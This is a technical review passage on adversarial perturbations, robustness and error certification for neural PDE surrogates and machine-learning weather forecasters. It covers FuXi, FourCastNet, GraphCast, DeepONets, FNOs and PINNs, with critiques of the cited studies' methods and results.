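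Without the perturbation, FuXi and WRF both predicted Typhoon Chanthu's track to within 100 km over five days. The perturbation moved FuXi's predicted track by more than 1,400 km. When Pu and colleagues added the same perturbation to WRF's starting state, WRF's track also moved by more than 1,400 km, in a broadly similar way. Without this comparison, FuXi's shift would have looked like a serious failure of the model. In both models, the perturbation changed the forecast more than random perturbations of the same size did. Pu and colleagues report similar agreement across 12 storms.

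So a large part of the change in FuXi's forecast was probably correct. This doesn't rule out bad inputs for FuXi, because the search did not look for disagreement between the two models. Removing fine detail also excluded the short waves on which other surrogates fail.

A search for starting states that improve forecasts, rather than worsen them, suggests that some of the effect is specific to each model. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used GraphCast to find 732 such states, which reduced GraphCast's loss at four days by 62% on average. The same states reduced the loss of Pangu-Weather, another learned forecaster, by only 21%. A real correction to the starting state should help both models, so much of GraphCast's gain probably came from compensating for its own errors.

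The size of the perturbation also matters. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that large perturbations grew at similar rates in learned and physical models. Tiny ones grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physical models (the butterfly effect), but slowly in most of the learned ones. Learned forecasters therefore typically respond too little to tiny perturbations, and a search for large output changes misses this error.

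However, responding more like a physical model does not make a forecaster more accurate. Pangu-Weather has versions with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. In the 1-hour version, errors grew rapidly, at close to the rate in a physical model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both effects to the training data. Data with coarse time steps leave out fast, small-scale motion, so the network learns the average influence of that motion on the large scales but not how quickly it amplifies errors.

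The solver-referenced objective is harder to apply once tiny differences in the starting state lead to very different weather, because a single physical run from x + δ is then only one of many possible outcomes. A fairer check would run the physical model many times from x + δ with slight random variations and count the surrogate as wrong only if its forecast lies well outside the spread of those runs.

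### FourCastNet

The early version of FourCastNet combines Fourier layers with a transformer, so it resembles an FNO more closely than the other forecasters here do. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked it by steering its 24-hour forecast toward the state expected at 120 hours.

Even a perfect forecaster would fail this test if the attack could change every variable. The attack could replace the starting state with the state expected at 96 hours, and the correct 24-hour forecast would then be the 120-hour state. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that FourCastNet is wrong. A physical model run could show this, but Arif and colleagues don't report one.

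They also ran a stealthier version that changes only the temperature two meters above the ground. They describe this perturbation as smaller than random noise, with a total size 0.565 times that of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. But the noise covers all 20 variables and the attack only one. At a typical grid point, the temperature change is therefore

0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations

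If this temperature has a standard deviation of about 20 K over the globe, the typical change is about 15 K, which a forecaster would almost certainly notice. Arif and colleagues also confined the changes to South America, where the attack altered the forecast but did not reproduce the target temperatures.

Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, alter GraphCast's finished forecast so that separate cyclone-detection software reports a track of the attacker's choice. This is a security problem that does not depend on GraphCast's accuracy. They then attack GraphCast itself, using the altered forecast as a guide for finding an input that would produce the false track.

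### Five scientific fields

Few studies look beyond a single application. *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Cell Reports Physical Science*, July 2026) covers climate modeling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) and wireless communication. The researchers report that small, structured perturbations disrupted predictions in all five fields, and that the pattern of failure differed between fields. They conclude that each field needs its own robustness tests.

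The same team's 2024 preprint, which contains the airfoil attack described earlier, covers these five fields in detail. In it, Zhang and colleagues compare random noise with a single step along the sign of the gradient.

| Field | System | Change to the input | Correct answer recomputed? | Reported effect of the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | FourCastNet | about 5%, at every forecast step | No | larger errors than with noise |
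| Chemistry | DeePMD-kit, for methane | about 1% of the atoms' coordinates | Yes | severe errors in energy and force |
| Fluid flow | NNfoil-C, for airfoils | 3% of surface coordinates | No | pressure error up to 20% |
| Quarks and gluons | network with temperature as its only input | 0.005 or 0.01 | Not stated | usually worse than noise, but not at every temperature |
| Wireless | network that selects an antenna beam | about 5% | Not needed: the score is the data rate | data rate falls from 2.2 to 1.6 Mbps |

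The methane test is the most convincing because Zhang and colleagues ran a quantum-chemistry program on the perturbed molecules. But "about 1%" understates the change. The team moved each coordinate by 0.05, presumably in ångströms, so the distance between two bonded atoms could change by up to 0.17 Å, or 16% of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond. The network had trained on only 160 configurations of methane, so some of the perturbed ones may have been unlike anything in its training data.

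For FourCastNet, they compared the perturbed forecast with the weather that followed the original state. They perturbed the state again at every forecast step, which would make a physical model's forecast drift too. They argue that such failures are "completely unseen in classical methods", but Pu and colleagues' result with WRF shows that a well-chosen perturbation can also greatly change a physical forecast.

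Random noise of the same size did much less harm to FourCastNet's forecasts but, as with the airfoil, this is only weak evidence of a fault. Suppose the output depends equally on n input values, and each value moves by ε. If every move pushes the output the same way, the total effect is n times the effect of one move. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √n times the effect of one. With FourCastNet's 21 million inputs, a perturbation that follows the gradient would therefore have about 4,500 times the effect of random noise.

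The number of inputs also explains part of the difference between fields. With one input, such as the temperature in the quark–gluon model, random noise has a 50% chance of matching the gradient's direction. At one temperature, noise caused a larger error than the gradient step because the error rose at first in the gradient's direction but was larger farther away in the opposite direction.

### How a designer finds surrogate errors without an adversary

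Even random errors in a surrogate can mislead a designer who uses it to optimize a shape. Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 wing shapes that all have a true drag of 100, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest predicted drag will be about 93.5, so the designer expects a 6.5% improvement and gets none, although the surrogate is typically accurate to within 2%.

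Gradients make this worse, because the optimizer can adjust the design to increase a favorable error. Let a be the design and u* the solution that the designer wants. Then

G(a) − u* = [F(a) − u*] + [G(a) − F(a)]

The optimizer can evaluate only the first bracket. If it reduces this bracket to zero, the design misses the target by exactly the surrogate's error. *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025) uses a squared version of this equation to explain why gradient-based design through an FNO tends to produce adversarial examples.

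The test problem was Darcy flow in reverse: finding a permeability map that produces a given pressure field. In one version the permeability varied continuously, and in the other it could be only 4 or 12. The surrogate was an FNO trained on 6,000 examples, and each method was tested on 100 target fields. In the table below, a generator is a network trained to produce realistic permeability maps.

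| Method | Relative error, continuous | Relative error, two materials | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 0.052 | 22.7 |
| Gradient search from a generator's output | 0.134 | 0.013 | 22.7 |
| Generator alone | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Statistical sampling with the FNO | 0.038 | 0.011 | 179 |
| Gradient search inside the generator | 0.023 | 0.011 | 9.16 |

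The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. If both used the same generator, the search on the continuous problem started from designs with a 3.7% error and ended at 13.4%, so the optimizer more than tripled the error. The same search improved the designs on the two-material problem. One likely reason for the difference is that continuous optimization can move toward permeabilities near zero, where the true pressure becomes enormous. With a random start, the largest error at any point was 757, compared with 0.236 for the best method.

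The errors appear to come from real solutions, since Yang and colleagues define design quality by the true response. But they don't report how close the surrogate predicted each design would come to the target, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.876 comes from the optimizer exploiting surrogate errors and how much from it getting stuck.

### Keeping the search where the surrogate is accurate

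Yang and colleagues' remedy is a generative prior, which restricts the search to designs that a generator can produce. The optimizer changes the generator's input q instead of changing the permeability directly, and the generator turns q into a permeability map P(q). The gradient passes back through both the surrogate and the generator.

They bound the error of the resulting design by

(error of the best possible design) + L·ε_P + 2ε_F

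Here ε_P is the distance from the best design to a nearby one that the generator can produce, L limits how strongly the surrogate responds to a change in the design, and ε_F is the surrogate's largest error on any design from the generator. The factor of 2 arises because the surrogate can overrate the chosen design and underrate the best one. An adversarial search over q could look for large values of ε_F. Yang and colleagues cite a similar 2023 method, LADA, which uses a generator to find realistic chip layouts on which a surrogate of the manufacturing process fails.

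Searching with the prior takes 9.16 seconds here, compared with 22.7 without it. However, the designer has to train a second network and will miss any good design that the generator can't produce. This limitation matters little for recovering an ordinary permeability map, but it is serious for designing a wing unlike existing ones.

Yang and colleagues also designed masks, the patterns that light passes through to mark computer chips. This is a true shape problem. Their method averaged 0.01 violations of the permitted edge error, compared with 0.21 for a numerical optimizer, and took a tenth of the time. Gradient search without the prior did not produce meaningful masks. Design through a surrogate can therefore beat a conventional method when the search stays among realistic shapes.

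The rain study by Ueyama and colleagues applies the same idea to weather, looking for interventions that could reduce extreme rain. They therefore treat the attack on GenCast as a design method that exploits the surrogate. Their alternative nudges GenCast's denoising steps toward less rain, which keeps the result closer to weather that is likely under the model. It removed 31% to 85% of the predicted rain, depending on the strength of the nudge, compared with 95% for the attack. Even at the strongest setting, it disturbed the forecast elsewhere less than a quarter as much as the attack did. It was also faster, at 8.4 seconds per event. But GenCast is both the surrogate and the prior, so an error in its learned distribution of normal weather can affect both.

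A trust region uses the solver instead of a second network. The optimizer may move only a limited distance from the current design before it runs the solver on the new one. It then computes

ρ = (actual improvement) / (predicted improvement)

and adjusts the distance. Suppose the surrogate predicts that drag will fall from 100 to 90, but the solver gives 98. Then ρ is 0.2, and the optimizer would typically halve the distance for the next step. If ρ is close to 1, it can lengthen the step. When the solver also provides gradients, the optimizer can correct the surrogate's value and slope at the current design, so that the two agree there and diverge only farther away.

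This method can reach designs that no generator would propose, but it needs a solver run for every step. If each run takes an hour, 20 steps take 20 hours. Checking only every fifth step reduces this to four hours, but the optimizer may have to discard up to five steps at once. A single check at the end takes one hour, but it can only detect a bad design after the search has finished. In each case, the designer should keep the best design that the solver has confirmed, because the design with the best predicted performance is also the most likely to score well because of a surrogate error.

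## Retraining on the failures and proving bounds

The inputs found by a search can also be used to repair the surrogate. Sun does this with a loop that starts from an ordinarily trained network:

1. Freeze the current weights and draw a batch of training inputs x.
2. For each x, use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation δ that raises the error.
3. Run the solver on x + δ to get the correct solution, G(x+δ).
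4. Adjust the weights to bring F(x+δ) closer to G(x+δ).
5. Repeat with the new weights, which may have different weak points.

The loop approximately minimizes the average, over the training inputs, of

max ‖F(x+δ) − G(x+δ)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

### Why a perturbed input needs a new label

Without step 3, the network would train on the old label G(x), which is a wrong answer once the true solution has changed.

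If training inputs are randomly perturbed but keep their old labels, the prediction that minimizes the mean squared error for an input z is a weighted average of G(x) over all the training inputs x that a perturbation could have turned into z. Suppose the input to the heat equation is a multiple of sin(y) whose amplitude has a standard deviation of 1, and the perturbations add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to that amplitude. This prediction is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times the correct one, so the network learns to multiply the amplitude by 0.724 instead of 0.905.

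If the training set is small and its inputs are far apart, only one input x could have produced z. The best strategy is then to identify x and return its solution, ignoring the perturbation.

This seems to have happened when Sun trained a Burgers FNO on randomly perturbed inputs that kept their old labels. Afterward, the FNO's error was 2.2% on the training inputs but 12.9% on test inputs. Both errors were below 2% before this extra training.

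The table compares this with other ways to continue training. The shifted sets contain inputs unlike the training data, such as rougher fields, larger amplitudes and square waves. The last column shows how much an attack increases the loss.

| Further training on Burgers' equation | Error, ordinary test inputs | Mean error, 50 shifted sets | Loss increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 5.9% | 0.0092 |
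| Random changes, old labels | 12.9% | 16% | 0.0428 |
| Random changes, solver labels | 0.16% | 3.7% | 0.0080 |
| Output-change search | 0.28% | 4.3% | 0.0058 |
| Solver-referenced search | 0.46% | 2.3% | 0.0031 |

The error columns show each network after about 7.4 hours of further training or, for the old-label run, after 1,000 passes through the data. The attack results come from other saved versions of the networks and cover 25 inputs each.

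Training with old labels made the surrogate more than four times as vulnerable, while solver-referenced training cut the loss increase by two thirds. Sun doesn't say which labels the output-change run used, but they were presumably solver labels, since a network trained only to keep its output steady could learn to predict a constant.

### How much the search adds

The first row is a weak baseline because that network received no further training. Training on random changes with solver labels is a better comparison because it also gives the network new, correctly solved examples. It produced the lowest error on ordinary inputs and, in separate tests with several attacks, the lowest worst-case error on in-distribution inputs. Solver-referenced training produced the lowest worst-case error on shifted inputs in those tests.

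Training time partly explains this. In 7.4 hours, the random method made 7,859 passes through the data, while the solver-referenced method made only 1,000. The random changes were also smooth fields, much like the ordinary inputs. If the surrogate will only receive such inputs, random changes with solver labels may be the better choice.

When the solver was run for the labels but its gradient was left out of the search, the mean error on the shifted sets was 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for the full gradient. But this simpler version did better on ordinary inputs, with an error of 0.24%.

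For Darcy flow, 24 minutes of solver-referenced training gave the lowest error of all the methods on 47 of 50 shifted sets, often about half the original error. But it raised the error on ordinary test inputs from 2.3% to 4.0%, and after about 40 minutes that error reached 4.8%. The longer run also did worse on some shifted sets, with the error on one set of smooth fields rising from 5.4% to 6.3%. Sun attributes the loss of ordinary accuracy to training only on perturbed inputs.

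Training with old labels did no visible harm on Darcy flow. It reduced the loss increase under attack from 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ for random changes with solver labels and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for solver-referenced training. The harm from an old label depends on how far the true solution moves. Here the random changes switched at most 5% of the cells, which may barely affect the pressure, so the old labels may have been nearly correct.

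For Navier–Stokes, Sun could run only six rounds of solver-referenced training. The error fell on 364 of 402 selected sets of random initial fields (91%). It fell on 366 of the 482 sets in the full pool, so only two of the 80 unselected sets improved. In a broader pool of 1,442 sets, the error fell on 1,015 (70%). The retraining probably helped on many inputs, but the 91% figure is too favorable. Sun also did not compare the method with others, so training on random input changes with solver labels might have worked as well.

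### An attacked error below the clean error

Keeping some unperturbed inputs in the training data should limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* does this for a DeepONet that solves Burgers' equation on 64 grid points, with a total budget of 600 simulations.

Training starts with 50 smooth initial conditions. In each round, differential evolution searches for damaging perturbations of validation inputs. The solver then labels 20 new inputs, some smooth and some perturbed at the weak points, and the network trains on the enlarged set. The minimum share of smooth inputs stays between 30% and 70%, and rises if accuracy on clean inputs drops. The second defense is a denoiser, a small network that compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers and expands them again before they reach the DeepONet.

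Every perturbation is a bump with the height

m · exp(−(j − c)²/50) at grid point j

The search chooses the center c and a magnitude m between −0.3 and 0.3. The attacked error below is the distance between the surrogate's prediction and the solver's solution for the perturbed input.

| Training | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% random bumps, 40% smooth | 3.97% | 4.53% |
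| Smooth inputs, with denoiser | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Search and retrain | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Search and retrain, with denoiser | 1.21% | 0.83% |

In the last row, the error found by the search is lower than the clean error, so it can't be the worst case for the same inputs. Setting m = 0 leaves the input unchanged, so the largest error over all allowed bumps must be at least the clean error. Either the search missed the worst bump, or the two errors were measured on different inputs.

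A good search should not miss it, because the search only has to choose a position and a magnitude. Trying 21 magnitudes at each of the 64 positions takes 1,344 evaluations per input. If the search maximized the change in the prediction, as in the same group's heat-exchanger study, it may have selected bumps that the surrogate handles correctly.

The attack used to test the defense also added the same kind of bumps as the training data. Even randomly placed bumps in the training data cut the error under attack from 12.15% to 4.53%, so much of the improvement may come from training on this shape. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* acknowledges that it used the same attack for training and testing, and that each result comes from a single run.

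The networks may also have received unequal amounts of training. The paper lists 200 epochs (passes through the data) for initial training and 100 for each update. If each update continued from the previous weights, the search-and-retrain networks processed about eight times as many examples as the others. This extra training could explain why their clean error is also much lower.

The proposed explanation for the denoiser, that it filters out high-frequency perturbations, doesn't fit this test. The bumps are broad and consist mostly of waves with wave numbers up to about 5, while the smooth inputs use wave numbers up to 4. Removing a bump would also be a mistake, because the correct solution includes its effect. The denoiser may still help in another way, such as by reducing overfitting.

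### Penalizing sensitivity

Huang and colleagues replace the solver with the PDE residual. Their method, StablePDENet, trains a physics-informed DeepONet to reduce the residual on the perturbed inputs that its search finds. The training loss also penalizes changes in the residual, through the term

‖r(x+δ) − r(x)‖² / (‖δ‖² + 10⁻⁶)

where r(x) lists the residuals of the prediction for input x at many points. After 5,000 ordinary training steps, the method computes new perturbations every 1,000 steps and reuses them in between, which saves time.

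For a linear equation Au = Bx, the residual is r = Ae, where e is the surrogate's error. A perturbation therefore changes the error by A⁻¹ times the change in the residual. If the penalty is small and A⁻¹ is not too large, the surrogate responds to the perturbation almost as the true solution does.

Sun criticizes StablePDENet for measuring stability by the network's own sensitivity. That criticism no longer applies to the revised paper, where the goal, as in Sun's work, is a surrogate as sensitive as the true solution. The two approaches still differ in their training signal, because Sun considers a residual weaker guidance than the solver's output.

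On Poisson's equation with perturbations of up to 0.05 at each sensor, the error was 791% after ordinary physics-informed training and 2.6% with StablePDENet. The errors were 54% and 2.7% for the heat equation, and 43% and 9.6% for Burgers' equation. Huang and colleagues solved each perturbed problem again, so these errors are measured against the solution for the perturbed input. On clean inputs, StablePDENet was slightly less accurate for the heat equation (2.3% error against 1.2%) and Burgers' equation (7.2% against 6.4%).

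However, Huang and colleagues built every test perturbation to attack the ordinary network, then gave the same perturbation to StablePDENet. Attacks on one surrogate often fail on another, as they did for the heat exchanger. Huang and colleagues say that this is not a worst-case test of StablePDENet. A worst-case test would require a new search against StablePDENet itself.

They also measured how far each output moved, divided by the size of the perturbation. The last column gives the size of the difference between StablePDENet's response and the true response.

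| Equation | True response | Ordinary training | StablePDENet | Error in StablePDENet's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.113 | 9.64 | 0.302 | 0.319 |
| Poisson | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Burgers | 0.328 | 1.64 | 0.422 | 0.207 |
| Helmholtz | 0.0143 | 0.0140 | 0.0128 | 0.0018 |

On Poisson's equation, the ordinary network responded more than 1,000 times too strongly. Its training sources were all cubic polynomials, which have only four free coefficients, while the attack could change 100 sensor values independently. As with the heat exchanger, training had not constrained most of the directions in which the search could move.

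A surrogate that ignored the perturbation would have a response error equal to the true response. For the heat and Poisson equations, that error would be about a third of StablePDENet's, so penalizing all sensitivity to these perturbations might have worked quite well. For Burgers' equation and the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves at a fixed frequency, ignoring the perturbation would give a larger error than StablePDENet's.

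The Helmholtz equation becomes extremely sensitive near resonance. In one such case, the equation's greatest true sensitivity was 0.528, and StablePDENet's local sensitivity was 0.514, with an error of about 3%.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

Even after retraining, a search gives only a lower bound on the worst error.

In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) tested a published PINN for the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread in groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points, but 21.09 at a million points. If large residuals occupy 0.001% of the domain, 10,000 random points have a 90% chance of missing them all.

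A proof must cover every permitted input, including those between the test points. It requires an exact definition of the permitted set, an exact description of the trained network, and a way to bound the network's output over the whole set. Bounding the error also requires a mathematical relation between the network's output and the true solution, because no solver can run on infinitely many inputs.

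### Exact proofs for small Fourier neural operators

Some properties don't require the true solution. A concentration can't be negative, for example, so a negative prediction is certainly wrong.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, checked such properties with Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. On a fixed grid, an FNO's Fourier transform, learned multiplication and inverse transform combine into one matrix. If the nonlinear function is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, so Z3 can represent it exactly. Z3 then searches for a permitted input that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved. Otherwise, it may return a counterexample or run out of time.

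They tested ten tiny FNOs that model a substance drifting, spreading and decaying in one dimension. The networks had 85 to 117 parameters and used grids of 8, 16 or 32 points. Inputs could range from 0 to 5, with a limit on the difference between neighboring points. The positivity property required every output to be nonnegative when all inputs were at least 0.1. The mass property required the average output to exceed the average input by no more than 0.05.

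| Property | Six linear FNOs | Four FNOs with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | 2 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 1 counterexample, 3 timeouts |
| Mass does not grow | 6 counterexamples | 4 counterexamples |

The two proofs took 0.1 seconds on 8 grid points and 2.3 seconds on 16. Each of the ten mass counterexamples took less than 10 seconds, and on seven networks they were worse than anything found by gradient search or among 5,000 random inputs.

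Gradient search found positivity violations in all four ReLU networks, including the three on which Z3 timed out. Because no proof of positivity existed for those three, the experiment doesn't show how long Z3 would need to prove a property that does hold for a ReLU network.

Both proofs concern linear networks, where finding the smallest output at each grid point is an ordinary linear program. ReLUs make the problem much harder because each can be on or off. With 8 grid points and 2 channels, 16 ReLUs already allow 65,536 combinations. A practical FNO with 128 grid points and 32 channels has 4,096 values in each layer, which Baheri and Laguna Peralta consider far beyond their current method. They suggest replacing Z3 with verification software designed for neural networks.

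They also tried replacing the Fourier part with a constant, which let them use grids of up to 64 points. Z3 then proved positivity for all eight networks tested, in at most 2.2 seconds each. These proofs apply only to the simplified networks. One of the four counterexamples for mass failed on the original network.

Even an exact proof of positivity is little evidence of accuracy, since a surrogate that always returned zero would satisfy both properties. A stronger result is possible if the equation is linear with fixed coefficients and the surrogate is also linear. The error F(x) − G(x) is then linear apart from a constant, so a linear program could find the exact worst case at each grid point. This method does not apply directly to Baheri and Laguna Peralta's networks, because the equation's coefficients varied between training examples and the networks did not receive them.

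### Certified residuals for PINNs

Eiras and colleagues bound the residual of a PINN at every point of its domain. Their method, ∂-CROWN, divides the domain into boxes. Within each box, it bounds every nonlinear function above and below by linear ones, then combines these bounds to bound the network's output, its derivatives and finally the residual.

The bounds are often too high because they combine extremes that don't occur together. If û lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its slope between −2 and −1, their product lies between −1.2 and −0.4, but it may never reach either end. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges, so the method keeps splitting the boxes where its bounds are furthest from the sampled values. It made two million splits for each equation.

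| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Proven upper bound | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

For the last two equations, the sampled maximum and the proven bound differ by about 1%, so the true maximum is known almost exactly. Training the Burgers network took 13 minutes, while the proof took three days. Eiras and colleagues also found that PIAT, the adversarial training method of Shekarpaz and colleagues, can lower the proven bounds.

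These bounds apply to the residual, not to the error in the solution. For the Allen–Cahn equation, the stability bound given earlier limits the error at t = 1 to 29.5 times the largest residual. The certified residual is √10.84 = 3.29, so the limit on the error is 97, even if the initial and boundary values are exact. This limit is useless because the true solution stays between −1 and 1. The network's measured average error is only 0.0079. A useful guarantee would need a much smaller residual or a better stability bound.

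A similar proof for a physics-informed DeepONet would have to cover all its permitted input functions. Splitting boxes becomes impractical with many inputs, because halving the range of each of 100 sensor values once creates 2¹⁰⁰ boxes.

Another approach is to check each prediction after the network makes it. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) substitutes the predicted values into the solver's own discrete equations. For a linear system Au = b, the prediction û has the residual Aû − b, and its error at grid point i is exactly

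ûᵢ − uᵢ = λᵀ(Aû − b), where Aᵀλ = 1ᵢ

Here 1ᵢ is 1 at point i and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the adjoint solution for that point. This gives the error relative to the solver's solution. A bound on the error relative to the exact solution must also include the solver's discretization error.

For Poisson's equation, A doesn't depend on the source, so one λ per point of interest works for every source. Checking the predicted temperature or pressure at a few critical points would then take almost no time. For Darcy flow, A changes with the permeability, so each new map needs a new adjoint solve, which takes about as long as solving the original problem.
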